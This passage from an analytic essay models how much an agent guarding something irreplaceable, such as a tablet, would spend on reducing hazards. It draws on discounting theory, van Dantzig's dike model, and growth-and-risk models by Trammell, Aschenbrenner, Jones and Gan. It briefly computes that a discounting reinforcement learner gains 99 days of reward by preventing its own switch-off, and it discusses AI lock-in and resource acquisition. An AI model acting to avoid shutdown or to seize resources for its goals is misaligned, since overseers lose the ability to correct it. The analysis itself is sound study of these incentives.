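Defending more places also takes more resources. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes a game in which the defender loses if the attacker takes even one point. To keep the same chance of winning, the defender must increase its resources in proportion to the number of points. With 100 points, a defender with less than 100 times the attacker's resources will lose more than half the time.

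Copies of a text reverse these roles, because the attacker has to destroy every copy and the keeper needs only one to survive. Copying is therefore still a good defence against someone who wants to erase something. It works badly when losing control of a single copy is enough to cause disaster, for example when a thief wants to read a secret or an intruder can use one compromised computer to alter all the others.

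Attackers don't always match a defender's spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who at first spends more as the defender spends more, then cuts back, and finally gives up when attacking is no longer profitable. This depends on the attacker caring about cost. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest less favourable to the defender, in which attackers can degrade the AI it has deployed. Attackers gain more from doing this as the defender deploys more AI, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as its investment grows.

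Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks that growth on both sides can first help the attacker and later help the defender. An article in War on the Rocks explains why, using the example of a program with 100 flaws, where the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 10%, the attacker finds about 9 flaws that the defender has missed. At 50% the attacker finds about 25, at 90% about 9 again, and at 99% about 1. A defender with the resources to find nearly every flaw ends up fairly safe, though it may go through a more dangerous period first.

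*AGI and Lock-in* avoids much of this problem by assuming an institution with overwhelming military and economic power. Its loyal AI systems would outnumber everyone else, so watching possible rivals would use only a small share of its output. In this part of the argument, Finnveden and colleagues are mainly uncertain about cybersecurity, since an attack on centralised systems might cause trouble worldwide. Their solution also shows that protection using few of the guardian's resources can impose large losses on other people. The institution might prevent anyone else from building a comparable power or leaving for another planet, and the computers needed for that could be cheap.

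### When each halving doubles the bill

A keeper will usually deal with the cheapest dangers first, so the hazards that remain will tend to be expensive to reduce. If the hazard rate is inversely proportional to spending (a/s), constant spending leaves it constant. If spending grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls as 1/t, which is still too slow for the text to have any chance of lasting forever, so spending has to grow faster than that.

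The table shows four budgets on the expensive curve. Each starts at one unit a year, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The variable u is 1 plus the number of centuries since the start.

| Yearly spending | Spending after a million years | Cumulative hazard over all time | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | infinite | 0 |
| u | 10,000 units | infinite | 0 |
| u^1.1 | 25,000 units | 1 | 37% |
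| u³ | a trillion units | 0.05 | 95% |

If the keeper's walls last once built, s can be its total spending so far. A constant yearly budget then makes s grow in proportion to time, which is still not quite enough, so the budget has to rise, though it can rise very slowly.

A growing economy could meet this demand for a while. If yearly spending on protection grew by 2% a year, the cumulative hazard would total only 0.05, provided the growth never stopped. But after 10,000 years, yearly spending would be about 10^86 times its original level, and that multiple is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

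The speed of light sets a slower limit. As Sandberg and Armstrong point out, a civilisation that spreads in every direction can reach only the matter inside a sphere whose radius grows at that speed. The sphere's volume, and so the number of copies it could hold, grows at most as the cube of time. Even if the keeper could use only the matter newly reached each year, its yearly supply would grow as the square of time. Both grow faster than linearly, so the limit alone doesn't rule out lasting safety on the expensive curve. But a keeper on that curve would have reason to use every star system it could reach to protect one text.

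The expansion of the universe is a stricter limit, because it will eventually carry the remaining galaxies out of reach. After that, spending could no longer grow, and the hazard would stop falling on either curve. If the keeper had by then collected a billion billion times its original budget, the yearly risk on the expensive curve would have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10^21. On the cheap curve, spending 61 units a year would reach the same risk.

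## Does discounting the future remove the drive?

Most of the years that a hundredfold stronger wall would protect are very far away, and an agent may care less about distant years than near ones. Exponential discounting, the usual form, gives a year that begins t years from now the weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the *discount rate*. At a rate of 1% per year, a year one century away counts 37% as much as the present year, and a year ten centuries away counts 0.0045% as much. These weights express how much the agent cares about each year, regardless of the chance that the tablet survives until then.

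Suppose each year of the tablet's existence has the value u. The year that begins t years from now contributes u × e^(−ρt), multiplied by the tablet's chance of lasting that long, e^(−ht). Adding up all future years gives

value of the tablet = u/(ρ + h)

Without discounting, the value was u/h, which grows without limit as the hazard shrinks. With discounting, it can never exceed u/ρ. At a 1% discount rate, a perfectly safe tablet is worth 100 "discounted years", meaning as much as 100 years that each count as fully as the present one. A tablet with a 0.1% yearly hazard is worth 91, so removing the hazard gains about nine discounted years. Removing a hazard of 0.01% gains about one, and removing a hazard of one in a million gains 0.01.

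The marginal value of safety is now

u/(ρ + h)²

The value of each unit of hazard removed still rises as the tablet gets safer, but it stays below u/ρ². At a 1% discount rate, cutting the hazard by one in a million per year is never worth more than 0.01 discounted years. For a keeper who counts every year equally, the same cut is worth 11,111 years once the hazard has fallen to 1 in 100,000 per year.

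Each halving of the hazard is worth more than the last until the hazard falls to about 1.4 times the discount rate. After that, each halving is worth less than the last, and eventually half as much. For the keeper who values each year of the tablet as much as one printed book, halving a hazard of one in a million is worth a million books without discounting, but only 0.005 of a book with a 1% discount rate.

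So this keeper stops when the next cut loses more than it gains. If each halving of the hazard means giving up one book, a keeper with a 1% discount rate stops at a hazard of about 1 in 5,000 per year. With a 0.1% discount rate, it stops at about 1 in 500,000. A keeper ten times as patient therefore accepts only a hundredth of the hazard, but gives up only about seven more books to reach it.

Discounting also changes how the keeper divides its yearly income between protecting the tablet and serving its readers. If doubling the protection budget halves the hazard, a keeper that doesn't discount spends half its income on protection. Suppose spending everything on protection would reduce the hazard to 0.1%. That keeper then accepts a hazard of 0.2%, while a keeper with a 1% discount rate spends only 23% of its income on protection and accepts 0.43%.

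Even with discounting, the marginal value of safety never reaches zero, so discounting stops an agent from putting more resources into safety only if the agent has another use for them or dislikes the effort.

### A hazard that works like a discount rate

The discount rate and the hazard rate affect the tablet's value only through their sum. The economist Menahem Yaari used the same structure in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). He weighted the benefit of consumption at each age by both the consumer's impatience and the chance of being alive to enjoy it, so a constant chance of death has the same effect on the weights as a higher discount rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the similar example of a creditor, who ought to charge more interest when the borrower is more likely to default.

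A keeper with a 1% discount rate and a perfectly safe tablet values it at 100 years. So does a keeper who doesn't discount but whose tablet has a 1% yearly hazard. If neither can affect the hazard, they make the same choices between earlier and later benefits from their tablets. But if a builder offers a wall that halves the hazard, the first keeper gains nothing, while the second gains another 100 years and has reason to want another wall.

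Reinforcement learning usually includes a discount too. The designer picks a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show how this corresponds to a constant hazard λ:

γ = e^(−λ)

A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance that the task ends at each step, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. Designers often want a discount for mathematical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) notes that without one, the total reward over an endless future would become infinite.

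The length of a step then matters a great deal. If each step is a day, removing a 0.1% yearly hazard is worth about 39 minutes of reward to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. If each step is a second, it is worth less than a millionth of a second. (This describes an agent that really maximises the discounted sum. The time preferences of a trained language model are a matter for measurement.)

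Discounting does not change the risk from the river. A tablet with a 0.1% yearly hazard still has a half-life of 693 years and will eventually be lost with probability one. But a keeper with a 1% discount rate gets 99.6% of the tablet's value from the first five centuries. By the keeper's own standard, the eventual loss removes only about nine of the hundred discounted years that a perfectly safe tablet would provide.

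### How high to build a dike

The Netherlands faced a real version of the keeper's problem after a storm in February 1953 broke through its sea dikes. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and covered over 150,000 hectares. The government appointed the Delta Commission, which asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, sets out their method.

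Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But in tide measurements from 1888 to 1937, the yearly chance of a high tide above a given level fell exponentially with the level, with no sign of an upper limit, so a dike of any height left some chance of a flood. Van Dantzig therefore looked for the height that minimized the cost of building plus the expected losses from all future floods.

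Let X be the height added to the existing dikes. The yearly chance of a flood is then p₀ × e^(−αX), where p₀ is the chance with the existing dikes and α measures how quickly extra height reduces it. Building costs a fixed sum plus k for each metre. A flood destroys property worth V, and the Dutch then repair the dike and restore the land. If future losses count at a discount rate ρ, their expected total is

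p₀ × V × e^(−αX)/ρ

The best height is the one at which another centimetre would cost exactly as much as it saves, which gives

X = (1/α) × ln(α × p₀ × V/(ρ × k))

(Van Dantzig writes the interest rate as a percentage, so his version has an extra factor of 100.)

His cautious estimates for Central Holland, the diked area from Amsterdam to Rotterdam, were α = 2.6 per metre, p₀ = 0.38% per year for dikes 4.25 metres high, V = 10 billion guilders, and k = 42 million guilders per metre. With that value of α, every 27 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood. For ρ he used a reduced interest rate of 2%, the ordinary rate minus the growth rate of national wealth. With these numbers, the optimal increase is 1.83 metres, for a total height of 6.08 metres. Van Dantzig also allowed for sinking land, and doubled V to cover human lives and other losses that have no market price. That brought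 the height to about 6.7 metres, but he considered this rather pessimistic and thought about 6 metres was reasonable.

The table applies the simple formula to other discount rates.

| Discount rate per year | Best dike height | Yearly chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.8 m | 1 in 15,000 |
| 2% | 6.1 m | 1 in 31,000 |
| 1% | 6.4 m | 1 in 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 7.2 m | 1 in 620,000 |
| 0.01% | 8.1 m | 1 in 6.2 million |
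| 0.0001% | 9.9 m | 1 in 620 million |
| 0 | no best height | |

The height grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ. A planner in the sixth row is 20,000 times as patient as one in the second, but builds only 3.8 metres higher and spends about three times as much on the added height. Real costs would rise faster, because a higher dike needs a wider base. In each of the first six rows, the remaining expected discounted losses are 16 million guilders, the price of raising the dike by 38 centimetres.

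At a discount rate of zero, the calculation gives no best height for the flood defence. Every height leaves some yearly chance of a flood, so the expected losses over an endless future are infinite, and adding another centimetre always saves more than it costs.

Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on a fluctuating interest rate at a "rather haphazardly chosen moment". Doubling the rate lowers the dike by only 27 centimetres, but it doubles the chance of a flood, which is proportional to the rate. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, corrects van Dantzig's treatment of economic growth but finds nearly the same proportionality. If the best flood chance is 1 in 3,500 per year at a 4% discount rate, it rises to 1 in 2,000 at 7%.

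Politicians settled for less safety than the formula advised. According to TU Delft's textbook page *Optimization Example*, the Delta Commission's figures led to a dike height of 5.83 metres and a flood chance of 1 in 125,000 per year, but the government chose a standard of 1 in 10,000. The calculation covered only water coming over the top. When engineers later studied other kinds of failure, such as weak soil, they found that river dikes built to a standard of 1 in 1,250 often had a failure chance of around 1 in 100.

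Patience matters more for the guardian of something irreplaceable, such as the original tablet, than for the Dutch, whose farmers can return to a flooded polder. A lower discount rate gives more weight to the distant years in which a loss might happen, and it also raises the value of the future that each loss would destroy. The hazard at which the tablet's keeper stops therefore falls with the square of the discount rate. As the discount rate falls, the wall still grows only logarithmically, but twice as fast as it does for the Dutch.

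The spending also continues after the dikes reach the best height. Van Dantzig estimated that they sink relative to the sea by about 0.7 metres per century, so someone has to keep raising them just to hold the hazard steady. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, which improves on his model, also finds that the best policy is to repeat the work periodically.

In an earlier report, *Economic decision problems for flood prevention* (1954), van Dantzig described an "anomalous case" in which expected losses grow faster than money earns interest, so no reserve fund could cover them forever. This can continue indefinitely if losses keep growing with a country's wealth, but not if sinking land is the only cause, because the chance of a flood can't exceed 1.

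### Discounting that slows down

Exponential discounting puts a ceiling on the value of safety because its weights fall so quickly. To see which other weights do the same, let D(t) be the weight on time t. Adding a very small constant hazard h to a perfectly safe tablet lowers its chance of surviving to time t by about h × t. The loss in value is therefore u × h multiplied by the sum of t × D(t) over all future time. That sum, the integral

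∫ t × D(t) dt

gives the marginal value of safety at zero hazard, for u = 1. It equals 1/ρ² for exponential discounting.

People don't seem to discount exponentially. In the early 1980s, as the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) recounts, the psychologist George Ainslie found that many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. The wait is six months in both cases, so an exponential discounter would choose the same way each time. Humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons all fit a *hyperbolic* curve better:

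D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. Here t × D(t) rises towards 1/k instead of shrinking, so the integral is infinite. Hyperbolic discounting puts no ceiling on the marginal value of safety.

The table compares six ways to weight the future, with k and ρ both at 1% per year. Values are in discounted years.

| Weight on time t | Value of a perfectly safe tablet | Marginal value of safety at zero hazard | Gain from halving a hazard of one in a million |
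|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a century, then 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.0025 |
| e^(−ρt) | 100 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1/(1 + kt)³ | 50 | 5,000 | 0.0025 |
| 1/(1 + kt)^1.5 | 200 | infinite | 1 |
| 1/(1 + kt) | infinite | infinite | 69 |
| 1 forever | infinite | infinite | a million |

The hyperbolic keeper gains about 69 discounted years from each further halving of the hazard, whether the hazard is one in a million or one in a trillion. If each halving requires giving up less than that, the keeper never has a reason to stop. If the sacrifice doubles with each halving, the keeper eventually stops, whereas the gains of a keeper that doesn't discount would double too.

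The fourth row is a borderline case. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the total value is finite when the exponent is above 1 and infinite when it is 1 or less. But the marginal value of safety stays finite only when the exponent is above 2. With an exponent of 1.5, the value of removing each further unit of hazard grows without limit, yet each halving is worth about 30% less than the one before, so this keeper will stop if every halving takes the same effort.

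Engineers can build agents that discount roughly hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues trained agents to estimate future rewards at many exponential discount rates at once, then combined the estimates to approximate the hyperbolic curve. Because the set of rates is finite, the slowest one determines the discounting in the very long run, and the ceiling returns. But the ceiling is extremely high if the slowest rate is one in a million per step.

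Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent put off safety work that it wants to do. Suppose k is 100% per year, and a repair costs 1 unit now and saves 1.5 units a year later. Today the saving is worth only 0.75, so the keeper doesn't make the repair. Ten years in advance, the cost is worth 0.091 and the saving 0.125, so the keeper plans to make it then. If it always measures delays from the current date, it will cancel the plan when the day comes, and the wall could crumble even though the keeper values endless safety.

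### Discount rates that come from uncertain hazards

The hyperbolic curve has the same form as the tablet's chance of survival when the keeper was very unsure of the hazard. In 1998 Peter Sozou used that mathematics to explain hyperbolic discounting, and Fedus and colleagues reproduce his argument. Suppose an agent cares equally about all times but might not survive to collect a later reward. If the agent knows that the hazard is constant and knows its size, it should discount exponentially. If its beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with average k, its chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), and it should discount hyperbolically.

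Sozou's agent also keeps to its plans. After surviving t years, it has learned that the hazard is probably low, and the k in its discount function has fallen to k/(1 + kt). If k starts at 100% per year, the saving from the repair would be worth 1.375 units after ten years of survival, so the agent would give up the 1 unit needed to make the repair.

This kind of discounting can't be a reason to stop reducing the hazard, because the hazard is its only cause. If Sozou's agent removes the hazard, it stops discounting altogether. The same applies to planners who discount only because the world might end. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounts future welfare at 0.1% per year to allow for the chance of extinction. That makes sense for a planner who takes the chance as given. But someone who used that rate to decide how much to spend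 on preventing extinction would be treating the danger as fixed while trying to reduce it.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about uncertain discount rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4% per year. The average weight on a year one century away is then 0.19, the same as at a constant rate of 1.6%. For a year ten centuries away, the equivalent constant rate is 1.07%. The further ahead the planner looks, the closer this rate gets to the lowest possible rate, because the 4% case contributes almost nothing to the average. Interest rates that fluctuate can have a similar effect. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes a 2009 result by Farmer and Geanakoplos, who found that if rates follow a particular kind of random walk, hyperbolic discounting becomes right for the distant future.

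With rates of 1% and 4%, the marginal value of safety still has a ceiling, at about 5,300 discounted years. But suppose a keeper thinks there is a 1% chance that it shouldn't discount at all, and it averages over the possibilities. At a hazard of one in a million, the next halving is then worth about 10,000 years, nearly all of it from that 1% chance. So an agent needs to be certain that it should discount, and at a rate safely above zero, for the ceiling to hold. (The averaging assumes that a year of the tablet has the same present value under every theory, which an unsure agent might not accept.)

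### When no plan is best

If the dike problem has an answer only because of discounting, an undiscounted planner may have no best choice. Tjalling Koopmans found a case of this in a 1965 paper on economic growth, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. In his model, a society decides how much to consume and how much to invest. Without discounting, a best plan exists if the society cares equally about the average welfare of every generation, but not if it cares equally about every person and the population grows exponentially.

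Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why. The society can save up for a burst of spending, and the longer it waits, the more people there will be to enjoy it, so waiting longer always looks better. In the limit, the society saves everything and nobody enjoys anything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" and suggested that an open-ended future places "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

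A keeper could fall into the same trap. Suppose it has a fund for the tablet's readers that grows by 2% per year, and the money is worthless if the tablet is lost before the keeper spends it. Waiting increases the fund's discounted expected benefit whenever the growth rate is higher than ρ + h. With a 0.1% hazard and no discounting, another century of waiting makes the expected benefit 6.7 times as large, so the keeper always waits and the readers never get anything. Either a 3% discount rate or a 3% hazard would make the keeper spend the fund immediately.

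Economists disagree about how serious the paradox is. Shiell removes it by ruling out any plan in which consumption per person ever falls, which leaves no burst of spending to save for. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that generations who gave equal weight to the future could get stuck saving forever. He thinks the real difficulty is that nobody can foresee when the world will end.

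The paradox weakens one step in the argument for endless spending on safety. When there is no best option, expected utility theory doesn't determine what the agent will do. An undiscounted dike builder might build forever, or it might pick some enormous height and stop. We can conclude that it never stops only if we also assume that it takes each improvement as it comes. Some undiscounted problems do have a best option, however. When the keeper divides a fixed income between walls and readers, the remaining hazard keeps the total value finite, so there is a best plan, which is to spend half on each.

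### Threats that are close

Discounting makes an agent care less about distant dangers, but it barely reduces the importance of a danger that is about to strike. Suppose a thief has an even chance of destroying the tablet today. For a keeper with a 1% discount rate and a 0.1% yearly hazard, stopping the thief is worth about 45 discounted years. Stopping a thief due in a century would be worth about 15 discounted years today, and stopping one due in a thousand years would be worth less than a thousandth of a discounted year. This keeper therefore has no practical reason to build anything because of the aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, who arrive in millions of years.

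The same is true of a much less patient agent. For a reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the entire future is worth 100 days of reward. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an asteroid strike would gain it about two seconds of reward, while preventing someone from switching it off tomorrow would gain it 99 days.

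## Why might a rich agent that discounts still push its hazard towards zero?

The keeper with a 1% discount rate stopped at a hazard of about 1 in 5,000 per year, because each further halving meant giving up a printed book and every book was worth the same. But a keeper who has already printed ten million books may hardly care about the next one. Discounting limits how much safety is worth, but the value of the book given up can still fall towards zero, so this keeper may go on halving its hazard past 1 in 5,000.

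Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this idea for a whole civilisation. A planner who discounts the future, at any positive rate, chooses how much economic output to sacrifice for safety. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, the planner reduces the danger fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting forever.

The equations below come from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 text, in which they conclude that faster technological progress usually makes an extinction-level catastrophe less likely. In the December 2025 version, they find that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate can be finite, because rapid development may itself be dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as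 existing technology carries any risk. Both versions rely on the same effect of wealth on a planner's willingness to pay for safety.

### The planner's choice

Let A be the most that the economy could consume in a year, which grows at a rate g as technology improves. The planner lets people consume a share x of it, so consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes on safety, either through bans on risky production or through services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

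h = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly new technology adds danger if nobody responds, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it.

The model requires β to be larger than α, so when technology improves, the planner can make the world safer by holding consumption fixed and spending all the extra output on protection. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A at fixed consumption halves the hazard, as on the tablet keeper's expensive cost curve. The model also requires β to be above 1, so that each further sacrifice achieves less than the one before.

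The benefit people get from consumption in a year is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or ln C if γ is 1. The units are such that at C = 1, life is worth no more than extinction. The number γ is the curvature of utility, and it determines how quickly people tire of getting richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. When it is 1.5, each doubling adds 71% as much as the last, and the total can never exceed 2.

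Suppose the planner considers letting people consume 1% more this year. The gain is 1% of C^(1−γ). The loss comes from the hazard, which rises by β per cent and threatens v, the discounted value of the whole future. At the best level of consumption, the gain and loss are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × h × v

When people are poor, the gain is larger than the loss even if they consume everything, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once the planner starts making sacrifices, the hazard is

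h = C^(1−γ)/(β × v)

If γ is above 1, discounting at rate ρ caps v, the value of the future, at 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). But as consumption C grows, C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero, and the hazard shrinks with it. The discount rate affects how high the hazard is at each date, but not whether it falls.

If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1 while v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls only as 1/t, too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and v grow at the same rate, so the hazard levels off above zero. Civilisation therefore has a chance of lasting forever if and only if γ is above 1.

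The table shows the results when the discount rate and the growth rate are both 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2.

| Curvature γ | Benefit of each doubling of consumption, compared with the last | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | levels off at 1% per year | 0 |
| 0.5 | 141% | levels off at 0.5% per year | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | falls as 1/t | 0 |
| 1.5 | 71% | halves every 173 years | above 0 |
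| 2 | 50% | halves every 104 years | above 0 |
| 3 | 25% | halves every 69 years | above 0 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, where estimates of up to 2 are standard. These estimates describe people at the levels of wealth economists have observed, but the model depends on the same curvature holding for people thousands of times richer.

### A simulated civilisation

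Their simulation uses the table's fourth row. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present. They set today's hazard to about 0.1% per year, the figure in the Stern Review. Solving the equations from then on gives the following path.

| Years from now | Potential output (today = 1) | Share consumed | Consumption (today = 1) | Hazard per year |
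|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 39% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 11% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 400 | 3.4% | 14 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 490 million | 0.0007% | 3,600 | 0.003% |

The hazard rises for another 25 years and then declines. Economists call this a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution that grows with an economy, then shrinks as people become rich enough to pay for clean air. In the long run the share consumed shrinks by 1.2% a year, but output grows by 2%, so consumption still grows by 0.8%. The hazard falls by 0.4% a year. The cumulative hazard from today onwards is about 0.43, which leaves a 65% chance of lasting forever.

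A much less patient planner also pushes the hazard towards zero, but later. With a discount rate of 20% a year and the other settings unchanged, the hazard peaks at about 0.75% roughly a century from now, and civilisation has about a 13% chance of lasting forever. The planner gives almost no weight to anything more than a few decades ahead, but it still protects the distant future because at each date it finds safety for the next few years worth paying for.

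The safety lasts only while the planner keeps sacrificing consumption. If people 300 years from now went back to consuming everything, the hazard would jump to 0.43 per year, a 35% chance of catastrophe in the first year. In the simulation, growth without sacrifices would raise the hazard by 2% a year forever, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. These results count against the lesson 2PM draws, that risk is "outrun" and that speed is the only instrument that reduces exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

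The planner's huge safety budget depends on the choice of β. An estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley implies that spending $400 billion over a decade would cut existential risk by more than 5%, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would then have to be above 86. With a β of 87, the hazard would fall by about 1% a year in the long run while the share consumed shrank by only 0.03% a year. After a thousand years of this decline, people would still consume about 70% of output. (The estimate covers only a small cut in consumption, so it can't establish that safety would stay this cheap.)

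Another version of the model assumes that protection comes from redundant safeguards that fail independently, like the keeper's backup copies. With γ at 1.5 and 2% growth, the hazard then halves every 69 years instead of every 173. The share consumed still shrinks towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/t.

### Safety as a luxury

The Stanford economist Chad Jones had earlier reached similar conclusions about wealth and safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes his 2016 work, in which inventors can develop either ordinary technology or technology that saves lives. As people grow richer, another year of life becomes worth more compared with another purchase, so society moves inventors towards safety. Growth competes with safety for inventors in this model, but it isn't harmful.

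In a simpler model from the same work, which Jones calls "Russian roulette", all the danger comes from developing new technology, and every proportional increase in technology carries the same risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if γ is above 1, the planner eventually halts growth altogether. It stops when potential consumption reaches

(1 + (γ − 1)/π)^(1/(γ − 1))

where π is the cumulative hazard from growing by a factor of e. If π is 0.01, the planner stops at a consumption level of 2,601 when γ is 1.5, at 101 when γ is 2 and at about 14 when γ is 3. On this scale, consumption today is about 9 in the simulation. The discount rate doesn't appear in the formula. Both the benefit of being richer and the loss from a catastrophe extend over the whole future, so impatience shrinks them equally.

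*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. According to the newsletter post *AI acceleration*, Jones found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain, since even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. Under the utility function above, with a γ of 1.5, a person at today's consumption level in the simulation already has two-thirds of the greatest possible benefit, so moving from that level to infinite consumption would justify at most a 33% chance of extinction. If γ were 3 and a year of life were still worth four times a year's consumption, as in the simulation, the limit would be 11%. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the risk of losing lives.

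In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones considers the size of the safety budget. Gan notes that Jones asks on the last page whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

Thorstad has objected to the idea that wealth will make people safe. He was responding to an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner alone, which found a Kuznets curve for existential risk. According to Harris, Thorstad considered its argument the best one for thinking that risk will fall, but objected that the danger in the model came from consumption, when it probably comes from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism.

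They are partly right. Technology now raises the hazard directly, but the planner can still cancel the increase by using less of it and buying more protection. That seems reasonable for a dangerous factory, which people can close, but less so for published instructions for making a virus, which remain available however little people consume. The planner would need defences good enough to offset that knowledge, and the model assumes that money can always buy them.

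### Safety research that comes first

Two papers by Gan from November 2026 study the months in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In both, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard from every later model by e^(−S), so each increase of 0.69 in S halves that hazard.

In the first, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A developer then moves computing power from customers to safety research, and the customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the period. If the research gets more of this power early on, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

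In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what it would take to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed limit. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit, so the developer needs to halve it about 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17 months. One plan is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development path with a larger stock of computers. Even if the research is only just productive enough to keep this plan within the limit, the overall chance of catastrophe is 8%. These numbers follow from one forecasting group's assumptions about AI risk, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

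Gan's developer invests in safety early, whereas societies in the growth models put it off until they are rich. Gan gives three reasons: customers' losses count the same at every date, the danger ends when the development period does, and learning depends on the *share* of computing power spent on safety, so a developer doesn't need to wait until it has more. Early knowledge also protects against everything that comes later, whereas the planner's sacrifices protect only the year in which it makes them. A guardian might therefore invest heavily in lasting protection at the start, and again later when it has run out of better uses for its wealth.

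### An agent whose goal is easily satisfied

Suppose the tablet's keeper needs one unit of resources a year to keep the tablet clean and dry, and gains nothing from spending more on upkeep. Its goal is then strictly bounded. If its income grows, it spends everything above that one unit on protection, because it has no other use for the surplus. Finnveden has made the same point about satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy.

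This keeper, with its modest goal, is the extreme case of a high γ. In the planner's model, with 2% growth, its hazard halves every 35 years at any discount rate, or every 17 years if its own technology adds no danger to the tablet (α = 0). In the same model, the more ambitious agent in the first row of the earlier table, which values every extra unit of consumption equally, accepts a hazard of 1% a year forever.

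But the keeper's motive can be very weak. In the simulation, the planner spends nearly 97% of output on safety 300 years from now, yet removing all the remaining hazard would make its future only about 2% more valuable by its own standard. It spends so much because extra consumption would also add very little. Permanently losing half of its potential output would lower the value of its future by only about 1.5%. If resisting that loss carried more than a 1.5% chance of destroying everything, the planner would do better to give up the resources.

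A weak motive can also give way to another aim. Suppose the planner has even a slight taste for something, such as printed books, whose value grows in proportion to the quantity. Once the planner is rich enough, that taste accounts for nearly all the benefit of consuming more, and the hazard settles at 1% a year, as it does for an agent with a γ of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one insatiable aim to absorb an AI's leftover resources. That happens in this model, and the planner then stops pushing its hazard towards zero.

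The drive to push hazard towards zero also depends on growing wealth. If the simulated economy stopped growing after 1,000 years, the hazard would stay at about 1 in 36,000 per year, giving civilisation a half-life of some 25,000 years. Growth needn't be exponential, but with a γ of 1.5, potential output has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for civilisation to have any chance of lasting forever. An agent that spreads out at the speed of light gains resources only as the cube of time, which is too slow. With a γ of 3, output only has to grow faster than the square of time, so cubic growth would be enough.

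### What the planner takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the planner can always lower the hazard without making people poorer. If α equals β, holding consumption constant only keeps the hazard constant. The best policy is then to stop consumption from growing and spend all further output on keeping the hazard from rising, and eventual catastrophe is certain. In the earlier version of the model, Aschenbrenner likewise warned that preventing catastrophe might be impossible if growth adds danger quickly and safety research soon becomes less productive.

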